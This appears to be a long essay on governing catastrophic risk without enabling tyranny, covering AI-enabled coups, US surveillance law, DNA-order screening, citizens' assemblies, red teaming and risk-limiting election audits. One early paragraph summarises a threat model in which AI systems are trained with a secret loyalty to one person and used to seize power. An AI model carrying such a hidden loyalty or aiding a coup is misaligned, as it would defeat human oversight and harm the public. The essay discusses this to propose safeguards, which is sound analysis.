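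Dictatorships have always ended so far, though they now last longer. Democracy Digest, citing the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, reports that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 since. A regime with a 4% chance of falling each year would last 25 years on average but have less than a 2% chance of lasting a century. A permanent tyranny would therefore need advantages that past dictators lacked, such as having no foreign rivals, which a world government could provide, or not needing human helpers, which AI might make possible.

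### Rulers who need nobody's consent

In August 1991, Soviet officials who opposed Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms detained him and took control of the government. Bostrom notes that at one point they held all three of the country's nuclear briefcases. But commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Dictators depend on the same kind of consent. From the end of the Second World War to the late 1980s, autocrats most often lost power in coups by rivals inside the regime, Steven Feldstein, who studies digital repression, said in an interview published by the Human Rights Foundation. A ruler therefore had to keep generals and officials willing to obey.

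Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove a check on coups, the need for soldiers and officials to cooperate. A head of state could replace them with machines built to obey one person. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into systems that an army later adopts. A small group might also have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. They recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, having outsiders inspect them for hidden loyalties, and giving several bodies access to the most capable ones.

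There is so far little evidence for the forecast that AI will let autocrats replace people who might resist them. In *The AI Autocrat* (2026), Seva Gunitsky and Schneier recall how Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at a Russian television channel, ran onto the set of the evening news in March 2022 with a sign against the war in Ukraine. In 2024 the propagandist Margarita Simonyan said a growing number of the RT network's anchors were AI-generated. A generated anchor will not protest, but reading the news is much easier to automate than keeping control of a city. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* also warns against assuming that AI simply favours autocracies, because its effects depend heavily on existing institutions and how people adopt it.

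*Democracy Dies in Data Centers* warns that replacing human labour will concentrate wealth and widen differences in power. A government that no longer needed its citizens' work would also have less to fear from a strike.

The designers of a protective institution can act on the argument before it is proven. Bostrom's freedom officers could at least refuse to report a peaceful protester. Software would be cheaper and could not be bribed, but it would remove the chance of refusal. If two copies of the same AI model held the two keys needed for an arrest, whoever controlled the model's training would control both. Keeping people in charge of arrests and the use of force would therefore preserve that safeguard as well as help catch the software's mistakes.

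### Who judges the danger

The comparison of risks also depends on whose estimates and values go into it. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) object that a small and unusual group has dominated the study of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. Both were researchers at centres in the field, at Oxford and Cambridge. By their account, the field's most influential approach combines three uncommon beliefs: that people should maximise total well-being, that technologically enhanced beings could live far better lives than humans, and that the distant future matters overwhelmingly. Its original definition of existential catastrophe would include a fair and sustainable world that stopped making major technological progress.

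Anyone who thinks a catastrophe would prevent trillions of future lives will accept a great deal of surveillance to make it slightly less likely. Cremer and Kemp say that relying on one unrepresentative view is risky when nobody knows which moral theory is right, though they do not say that people who hold this view are wrong.

They also argue that surveillance would target the wrong people, because armies, powerful states and technology companies create most of the hazards and control the surveillance. This is a good objection to relying on preventive policing alone, though Bostrom proposed global governance partly to restrain states. Their evidence that emergency powers make disasters worse is less convincing. They cite a study which found that more people died in natural disasters when governments used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the size of the disaster. But governments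 may also use more provisions when a response is already going badly.

Cremer and Kemp want democratic deliberation about which risks to take, and more attention to banning dangerous technologies. They point out that research on weather weapons seems to have declined after a 1976 treaty banned their use. But a ban on work that a small laboratory can do would require inspectors, who would need some of the same protective powers. Elections are not a sufficient safeguard. The elected US Senate passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1, though with little of the deliberation that Cremer and Kemp consider essential to democracy.

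In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) examine the language people use to claim such powers. They draw on securitisation theory, which studies how leaders present an issue as a threat to survival to justify exceptional measures. This language changes in two ways when it is applied to humanity as a whole. First, it shifts from threats, which are usually close and identifiable, to risks, which may be distant and uncertain, so the measures can spread and have no obvious end. Second, somebody must speak for humanity, and Hobson and Corry fear that this would be a global security elite from already powerful countries.

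Their argument explains how a government could misuse a real danger, but it cannot show whether a particular danger is real. An engineered virus would threaten people everywhere, however politicians described it. New institutions should settle beforehand who can declare that humanity is in danger and who can declare that the danger has passed.

### What happened after 2001

The United States has tried large-scale surveillance in response to a frightening threat. In *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough*, Schneier and the civil liberties lawyer Cindy Cohn (2026) describe how it expanded beyond its original purpose. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government secretly began to collect Americans' telephone records. It relied on the president's own authority until 2006, then on a new interpretation of the Patriot Act. Officials confirmed the programme only after Edward Snowden's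 leaks in 2013. In 2015 an appeals court rejected the government's interpretation of the Act, and Congress ended the indiscriminate collection.

Schneier and Cohn argue that mass surveillance has become routine in police work and immigration enforcement, and that agencies buy data from private companies. They say the national security community has never published a full analysis of the costs and benefits. A federal privacy board examined parts of the system in 2014. It found no case in which the telephone records programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, but it judged another programme, Section 702, to be valuable.

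Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies require American companies to hand over foreigners' communications without a court order for each target. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies also receive messages between those targets and Americans, which the FBI can search without a warrant. In testimony to Congress, Goitein (2026) described baseless searches for the communications of protesters, journalists, campaign contributors and members of Congress.

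The programme's defenders can cite its use against weapons proliferation as well as terrorism. Just Security's *A Response to the Brennan Center's "Myths and Facts"* cites the government's claim that 70% of the CIA's successful disruptions of proliferation derived from the programme's data. This is a strong argument for collecting foreigners' messages, but it has much less bearing on whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the data for an American's messages.

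Surveillance can do harm even when nobody misuses the files. *Chilling Effects* (Penney and Schneier, 2026) lists surveillance, personal threats, uncertainty and abuse of power among the things that frighten people out of dissent. In 2016, Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism fell sharply after Snowden's leaks, although reading the articles was legal. *Expert Views on Privacy and Civil Liberties 25 Years After September 11* (Laperruque, 2026) surveyed nine privacy and civil liberties experts. They generally agreed that Americans' rights had declined, which is not surprising given their field, but disagreed about how much.

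### Narrow mandates, expiry and courts

Bostrom's argument supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes. Legislators could write that limit into an agency's mandate. Pathogen inspectors, for example, might be allowed to search a laboratory's freezers but not to pass evidence of tax fraud to other officials. The limit would be hard to maintain when inspectors find something shocking outside their mandate, because the public will ask why they ignored it. Goitein notes that when Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, it also allowed agencies to search the data without any suspicion when vetting foreign travellers.

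The same renewal wrote the FBI's internal approval rules into law. The FBI's searches for Americans' data had fallen from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose by a third to 7,413 in 2025. Limits can therefore greatly reduce the use of a power without removing it. But the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law warned of continuing violations and weaker oversight since 2024.

Section 702 also had an expiry date, and it lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continued. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that existing court orders remain valid until they expire, and the court had reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March. Two Senate committee chairs also urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill any gap. In November, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New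 Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported a push to restore the law before newly elected members took their seats.

The lapse at least gave opponents a chance to demand a warrant rule in return for renewal. A stricter expiry clause would end existing orders within weeks and specify what happens to the stored data. It would need a wind-down period so that an agency did not lose track of a real plot overnight.

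Independent courts can refuse what a legislature has allowed, but they need to hear both sides. The secret court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance usually hears only from the government. From 1979 to 2012 it rejected 11 of about 34,000 applications, though this understates how much it restrained the government, because the judges often made officials change a request before approving it. Since 2015 the court has been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue the other side in important cases. A court for a pathogen agency could have such a lawyer from the start.

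### Monitoring that reveals less

Bostrom suggested reducing the danger through "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must consent before a surveillance system operates, and each official sees only the information that a decision requires. Screening of DNA orders already works partly this way. SecureDNA, a free screening service, lets a supplier check an order without showing it to the people who run the service, and without seeing their list of dangerous sequences. In simplified form, the method has four steps:

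1. The supplier's computer converts a short stretch of the order into a number, h, and raises it to a random secret power, r. The arithmetic is of a kind that nobody can feasibly reverse without knowing r.
2. Several servers, each holding part of a second secret, k, together raise the result to the power k. None of them knows the whole of k.
3. The supplier's computer removes r, which leaves h^k.
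4. A database holds the same kind of scrambled number for every dangerous stretch. If one of them equals h^k, the order contains that stretch.

The people who run the database learn about matches and almost nothing else, but they can change what counts as a match by changing the list. In 2021 Apple announced a similar system to detect known images of child abuse in users' photographs. Critics warned that governments would demand that other images be added, and Apple abandoned the plan the next year. A safer system would require several independent parties to approve each addition to the list.

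This approach suits a rule about a specific thing, such as a sequence or a sealed container. It would not help the freedom officers much, because they would have to judge a person's intentions from everything that person does.

### Authority at several scales

Governments can also avoid a single point of failure by giving overlapping powers to several authorities. Since the early 1990s, Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear sites through a joint agency, while the IAEA inspects both countries. To hide a weapons programme, either government would have to deceive both sets of inspectors, neither of which has any power over ordinary citizens.

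Different tasks also suit different scales. In the 1970s, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared American police forces and found that small and medium-sized departments patrolled at least as well as large ones, while crime laboratories benefited from size. In a system for regulating pathogens, local inspectors could make visits, national agencies could issue licences, and an international body could handle outbreak alerts and keep a shared register.

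Overlapping authorities cost more, and each may assume that another is watching. They also don't solve Bostrom's hardest case, in which one country refuses to take part and a single laboratory there could start a global pandemic. The other countries would then have to persuade, pay or force it to take part.

### Citizens as overseers

Courts and legislatures belong to the state they are supposed to check, which is a reason to consider involving outsiders. Schneier discusses two ways to do this, sortition and liquid democracy.

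To form a citizens' assembly, organisers invite thousands of randomly chosen households. They then draw members from those who accept, so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and similar traits. Members hear experts, discuss the issue over several weekends and vote. Nobody can bribe them in advance, because nobody knows who they will be, and they don't face re-election.

Low response rates make the process easier to manipulate. If activists were 1% of the population and always accepted, while only 4% of everyone else did, they would make up about a fifth of the volunteers. Matching volunteers by age or region would not correct this. Climate Assembly UK, which sent 30,000 invitations and received fewer than 2,000 replies, also balanced its members by how worried they were about climate change. Recruiters can cheat as well. In 2018 Ireland's assembly removed seven members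 after learning that a recruiter had found them through personal contacts. The people who choose the question and the experts have even more influence.

Trials of citizens' assemblies show that ordinary people can handle hard questions, but also that governments can ignore their recommendations. An Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended legalising abortion, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. In France, President Macron promised to pass on 150 citizens' proposals on climate policy "without filter". His government then dropped or weakened many of them, and the members rated its response about 3 out of 10 on average.

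These assemblies advised on public questions, whereas overseers of a surveillance agency would have to read secret files. The closest precedent is the American grand jury, in which citizens decide behind closed doors whether to charge a suspect, usually after hearing only the prosecutor. Federal prosecutors brought about 162,000 cases in 2010, and grand juries refused to indict in 11. Yet in 2025 grand juries in Washington repeatedly refused to indict people arrested during a federal crackdown, so citizens can resist the government when they distrust it. A panel that reviewed a random sample of an agency's searches would need its own lawyer and investigator, and the power to publish its findings.

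Under liquid democracy, members can hand their vote to someone else, who can pass it on, and members can take their vote back at any time. This lets busy people rely on experts without giving up control for years, but a few people can accumulate many votes. The German Pirate Party used such a system from 2010, and one linguistics professor gathered so many votes that *Der Spiegel* called him the most powerful Pirate. Christoph Kling and colleagues reported in 2015 that the party's "super-voters" could have swung many decisions but usually sided with the majority. This is mildly reassuring, but the party was small and its super-voters had little to gain from abusing their power.

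Delegation can also waste knowledge. Suppose eight members of a committee are each right 60% of the time and a ninth is right 70% of the time. The majority is right about 76% of the time if all nine vote independently, but only 70% if the eight hand their votes to the ninth. In two experiments that Alessandra Casella and colleagues reported in 2022, people delegated more often than they should have, and the groups did worse than when everyone voted.

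Under liquid democracy, people can delegate their votes to others, so an attacker needs to bribe or threaten only the few delegates who hold the most votes. Keeping the delegations secret would hide who those delegates are, but publishing them would let an employer check where staff had sent their votes. These problems make liquid democracy a poor way to supervise a secret agency day to day. It might work better for an occasional public decision, such as whether to renew the agency's mandate, if each delegate could hold only a limited number of votes.

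## What security experts can contribute

Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, describes the habit of asking how somebody could make a system fail. Someone with this mindset who hears about a new voting scheme immediately wonders whom to bribe. Schneier gave the example of a toy ant farm that came without ants. Buyers sent in a card with their address, and the company posted them some. Schneier's friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anybody he named.

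Schneier suspects that this outlook is harder to teach than a technical skill such as cryptography, though he praised a University of Washington course that tried to teach it. After one student collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, she worked out how a thief could do the same.

Several readers objected that good engineers also plan for failure. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, replied that engineers mostly plan for accidents, not attacks, but that listening to the engineer is often better because accidents can be far more common.

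The habit of looking for ways to misuse a system is also useful to attackers. One reader wanted people to ask how each new bill could be misused, and another replied that many legislators already do, to make sure they can misuse it. Schneier called the similarities between the security mindset and the criminal one "pretty deep and essential". An institution therefore needs procedures that bring weaknesses to the attention of people who will fix them.

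### Methods an institution could borrow

In 2007 investigators from the Government Accountability Office invented a company and applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a licence to buy radioactive material. The commission granted it within 28 days without visiting the company. The investigators then altered the licence to remove its limit on quantity and found suppliers willing to sell to them. They withdrew an application for a second fake company when state regulators said they would visit. The commission tightened its checks, but in a repeat test reported in 2016, one of three fake companies still got a licence.

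These investigators were acting as a red team. They obtained a real licence for a fake company, which was harder for officials to dismiss than a guess that reviews on paper were weak. A legislature could test a draft rule in a similar way. It would give the red team the text, a role (such as a laboratory that wants to avoid inspection) and several weeks to find schemes that the text permits, perhaps with help from AI systems like those that search for tax loopholes. The drafters would have to close each loophole or explain in writing why they had not.

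The security experts who look for flaws in a new institution's design should not be the people who draft it. Emmett Shear, a programmer who commented on Schneier's essay, found that he could not build things and break them on the same day. If a red team finds no flaws, the design may still have some, because other people or more time might have found them.

Outsiders find weaknesses too. Under coordinated disclosure, they report a weakness privately to the software company and publish it after a fixed period, often 90 days. This gives the company time to write a patch and a reason to finish it before the weakness becomes public. The researchers who got redesigned proteins past DNA screening followed much the same procedure.

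Private disclosure works only if the person who finds a flaw has someone to tell and need not fear the reaction. In 2021 a reporter at the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* noticed that a Missouri state website exposed teachers' Social Security numbers. He told the state and held his story until officials had removed the page. Governor Mike Parson called him a hacker and referred the case to a prosecutor, who declined to bring charges. Loopholes in laws are also hard to fix privately, because a bill to close one makes it public before the change takes effect.

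Some organisations pay people to report security flaws. In 2016 the US Defense Department invited hackers to attack some of its public websites and paid about $75,000 for 138 valid reports. A treasury would find it harder to buy reports of tax loopholes, since an adviser could earn far more by selling a good scheme to clients. Rewards would mostly attract students, academics and others who have no clients. The treasury would need staff to sort good reports from bad ones, and it should exclude the people who draft its tax rules, who could otherwise plant flaws and collect the reward.

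Incident reporting draws on past failures and near misses. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but not TWA's. Since 1976, American aviation workers have been able to report such incidents confidentially to NASA, which removes their names and circulates the lessons. The FAA usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes, so the scheme is much better at finding honest mistakes than sabotage.

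Serious failures also need investigators who don't work for anyone they might blame. In 2022 the United States created a Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled on the agency that investigates air crashes. Two years later the board blamed a Chinese intrusion into government email partly on avoidable errors at Microsoft. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. Unlike the air-crash agency, the board was established only by executive order, not by statute.

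Security experts have also learned to ask who pays when a system fails. Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore wrote in 2006 that American banks generally had to refund disputed cash-machine withdrawals unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could more easily leave customers with the loss. British banks spent more on security and still suffered more fraud, apparently because their staff had little reason to take complaints seriously. Security experts can identify who could prevent a failure and who would bear its cost, but this is useful only if somebody has the authority to shift the cost.

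### Auditing an election

Security experts have probably had their clearest success in elections. After the disputed Florida count of 2000, many American states bought electronic voting machines, some of which kept no paper record. Computer scientists objected that nobody can guarantee that software is free of errors or tampering. They proposed that voting systems be "software independent", meaning that an undetected fault in the software could not cause an undetectable change in the result. In practice, this means keeping paper ballots that voters can check and that officials compare with the machines' results.

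Counting every ballot by hand is slow, so statisticians devised the risk-limiting audit. Officials check randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won, or until they have counted every ballot. Lindeman and Stark (2012) define the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full count when the reported result is wrong. With a limit of 10%, auditors have at least a 90% chance of correcting a wrong result. Fewer than one audited result in ten should end up wrong, because most reported results are right to begin with.

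Suppose a candidate reportedly won 60% of the valid votes. In the simplest version, called a ballot-polling audit, officials proceed as follows:

1. They confirm that the paper ballots are complete and secure, and list how many each box contains.
2. They choose a ballot using random numbers that they generate in public, often by rolling dice.
3. They keep a score, T, which starts at 1. A vote for the reported winner multiplies T by 1.18, and a vote for anyone else multiplies it by 0.82. Blank and invalid ballots don't count.
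4. If T rises above 9.9, they stop and the result stands.
5. If T falls below 0.011, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the reported result. Otherwise, they draw another ballot.

The two multipliers are twice 59%, which is slightly below the winner's reported share, and twice the remaining 41%. T therefore measures how much better the sample fits a 59% win than a tie. If 60 of the first 100 ballots are for the winner, T is about 7.3 and the audit continues. If 72 of the first 120 are, T is about 10.9 and the audit stops. An evenly split sample would lead to a full count after about 274 ballots.

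The 10% limit works like a fair bet. If the election was a tie, each ballot is equally likely to multiply T by 1.18 or by 0.82, which average 1. A gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair game until they have either $9.90 or about one cent reaches $9.90 10% of the time. If the reported winner actually lost, T is even less likely to reach 9.9.

A comparison audit examines fewer ballots, but the voting system must report how it read each ballot. Auditors check those readings against the paper ballots. If they find no errors, they can stop after examining 4.8/m ballots, where m is the winner's lead as a share of all ballots. The table assumes a 10% risk limit, two candidates and no invalid ballots.

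| Winner's share | Lead | Ballots in a polling audit (average) | Ballots in a comparison audit (no errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 points | 120 | 24 |
| 55% | 10 points | 480 | 48 |
| 52% | 4 points | 3,860 | 120 |

The number of ballots needed to confirm an election result hardly depends on how many people voted. Lindeman and Stark calculated that checking about 97 of 13.7 million ballots could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 victory in California, where he won 61% of the vote.

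### Use and effect

Seven states required risk-limiting audits in August 2026, according to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*. Another 36 required traditional audits, which usually check a fixed share of ballots, machines or precincts regardless of how close the race was. Texas officials count 16 states that use risk-limiting audits, which matches the MIT figures after adding six states that have run pilots and three where officials may choose to use them.

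Risk-limiting audits, which are designed partly to catch hacking, had their hardest test so far in Georgia in 2020, where Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 0.3%. The lead was so small that officials counted all five million or so ballots by hand, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020). The count confirmed Biden's win but also turned up about 2,600 ballots in Floyd County that officials had mistakenly left unscanned.

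Recent election audits have found very little wrong. In November 2026, Georgia's auditors examined more than a million ballots in 20 contests and matched 99.98% of the votes they checked (Focal News, *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match*, 2026). Colorado has run these audits statewide since 2017, and its officials say none has found a discrepancy caused by faulty voting equipment (Focal News, *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says*, 2026). Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from several kinds of audit across the country (*Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count*, 2025).

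Audits have done less to settle political arguments. Six weeks after Georgia's hand count, Trump telephoned the state's top election official and asked him to "find" 11,780 votes. The audit did not persuade Trump, but it probably made it easier for the official to refuse. Texas began its first mandatory statewide audit in November 2026, after a Democrat had won a Senate seat by 12 points. Radcliffe (2026), in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*, quotes the activist Joe Oltmann as saying that "a dice roll is not an audit". Oltmann wanted a full hand count, though a few hundred random ballots would usually be enough to confirm a lead that large. The former CBS correspondent Lara Logan wanted officials to check voters' eligibility too. She was right that an audit of ballots can't do this, but a full hand count can't either.

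*What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* (Jaffe, Loffredo et al., 2023) reports survey experiments with 2,000 Americans in which people's confidence generally depended much more on how officials conducted an audit than on its results. This is a good reason to conduct audits openly, but a well-staged sham audit might also reassure people.

*Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) defines a correct election result as the one that a perfect hand count of the paper ballots would give, so if somebody has replaced the ballots, an audit may confirm a fraudulent result. Lindeman and Stark warn that an audit "might be mere theater" without evidence that nobody has added, lost or altered ballots.

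In 2024, Georgia's voting touchscreens printed each voter's choices both as text and as a code for the scanner, and auditors counted the text, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. They could therefore catch a machine that printed a false code. But if the machine also changed the text, only the voter could notice, and few might. In a mock election that University of Michigan researchers ran around the time of the 2020 vote, only about 7% of voters told a poll worker that their printout was wrong.

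The pathogen agency could borrow random checks, but they would protect it less than they protect elections. Fraud must usually affect many ballots to change an election, whereas a single bad licence could start a pandemic. If 5% of the agency's 400 yearly decisions were bad, an auditor who reopened 59 at random would have at least a 95% chance of finding a bad one. If only one decision were bad, the chance would be about 15%. Random checks are good at finding widespread carelessness, but the agency would still have to examine its most dangerous cases individually.

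### The limits of security expertise

Security experts have a mixed record in their own field. Saltzer and Schroeder published their principles in 1975, yet researchers catalogued about 40,000 new software vulnerabilities in 2024. Part of the increase over the years comes from there being more software and more people searching it for flaws, but many of the flaws are of kinds experts have understood for decades. Knowing how to do better has not been enough, because buyers can rarely tell secure software from insecure software and sellers rarely pay for the harm.

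Prevention has sometimes worked better than repair. Google began writing new parts of its Android system in programming languages that rule out a common type of memory error. Such errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. This supports Schneier's case for building security in, although Google could make the change without a legislature's approval.

Governments also find weaknesses they don't fix. In 2016 British officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe one. By June 2020, several months into the Covid-19 pandemic, the government had completed only 8 of the exercise's 22 recommendations. A second red team would have helped little, because the government needed someone with the money and authority to act on what the first exercise had shown.

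Focusing on enemies can also draw attention away from ordinary dangers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States moved its disaster agency into the new Department of Homeland Security. In 2005, nearly three-quarters of the department's grants for first responders went to programmes focused on terrorism. Hurricane Katrina struck that August and killed more than a thousand people. Planning for storms had received less attention than the danger warranted, although the grants did not cause the failures that followed the hurricane, and some of the equipment they paid for was useful in any emergency.

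Officials also have reason to choose protection that people can see. In *Security Engineering*, Anderson cites a pilots' group which complained that airports did little to screen ground staff or guard aircraft parked overnight, while passengers queued for searches. The searches were also unreliable. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had got banned items past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Schneier uses the term "security theatre" for measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. Reassurance has some value, since frightened people may stop flying and drive instead, which is more dangerous. But visible measures can use up the budget for effective ones.

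Knowing how to attack an institution does not settle whom it should serve. A dictator's security staff can write an excellent threat model in which the adversaries are journalists. In a democracy, experts may make a political choice without noticing. For example, they might treat a slow public hearing as a flaw because it delays patches, when the people who use that hearing may consider it the most important part of the system.

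### How officials see catastrophic risk

The people who run existing institutions must also accept any proposal for new ones. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. The interviewees included civil servants from Britain, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and people from companies and charities. The interviews ran from late 2019 into 2020.

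Most of the interviewees agreed with Schneier that existing arrangements were inadequate and that governments would improve them only after a disaster. In late 2019 one government adviser predicted that the world would take pandemics seriously only once it was too late, just as Americans had changed their thinking about terrorism after 2001.

But several interviewees were sceptical of designing systems from scratch. A UN health specialist blamed turf battles between agencies and said that "no matter what lovely system you want to create, it doesn't work". Nobody suggested new public bodies, such as commissioners for future generations, without being prompted. Interviewees had more hope for research funders, professional codes, insurers and small changes by individual officials.

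Nathan and Hyams distinguish two kinds of obstacle. Some risks get little attention because officials are busy (one interviewee compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs) or because agencies lack a common vocabulary. A finance ministry that gets a request for "preparedness" money, for instance, will ask what the word means and what return to expect. Modest reforms could help with these problems. Competition between states and the short-term pressure of elections are much harder to overcome, because powerful people benefit from the existing arrangements.

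One interviewee persuaded a congressional aide to change a few words in a directive, which steered a significant amount of money to research on the ethics of a catastrophic risk. The interviewee said the aide's boss, a member of Congress, neither cared about the issue nor understood it. Nathan and Hyams rightly present this as a sign that individuals can make a difference. But lobbyists use the same route to get tax breaks into bills, and anyone designing an institution to block them would also shut out well-meaning reformers.

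Nathan and Hyams found their 16 interviewees through trusted contacts and referrals, and don't claim that they represent policymakers in general. Later evidence suggests that official language has changed. One interviewee had hoped that within three to five years they could mention global catastrophic risk to a general without seeming like a "doomsday prepper". In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which ordered an assessment of such risks, and the research organisation RAND published one in 2024.

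The same year, Britain's public inquiry into Covid-19 reported that officials had planned for the wrong kind of pandemic and had suffered from groupthink. It recommended that the civil service regularly use red teams to challenge its emergency plans. This directly endorses a security method, but it is too early to assume the government will act on it, since the recommendations from Exercise Cygnus were not all carried out before the pandemic.

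### Other knowledge the design needs

Election audits succeeded because security experts worked with people in other fields. Statisticians supplied the rule for when an audit can stop, election officials knew how counties store their ballots, and legislators gave the audits legal force. Even so, Colorado took four years to go from its first trial to a statewide audit, partly because its counties used different voting systems.

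Schneier invites philosophers, law professors and activists to his workshops along with technologists, and a pathogen agency would need at least as wide a range of people. Lawyers would have to say what inspectors may search and how a laboratory can appeal. Political scientists could identify who could block a repair, and economists could work out whether a fine would make laboratories more careful or just more secretive.

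The designers would also have to consult people who live near the laboratories, work in them or depend on their vaccines. These people know things that experts don't, such as which safety rules the staff routinely ignore, and they have a right to a say in which risks they bear. At the 2024 workshop, according to Schneier's notes, the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg said that English juries once gave the state local knowledge in exchange for greater political standing. She argued that designers of modern citizens' panels should ask what the members will get in return. Technicians who report a colleague's carelessness take a personal risk for the public's benefit, and an agency that doesn't even protect them from dismissal will probably receive few reports.
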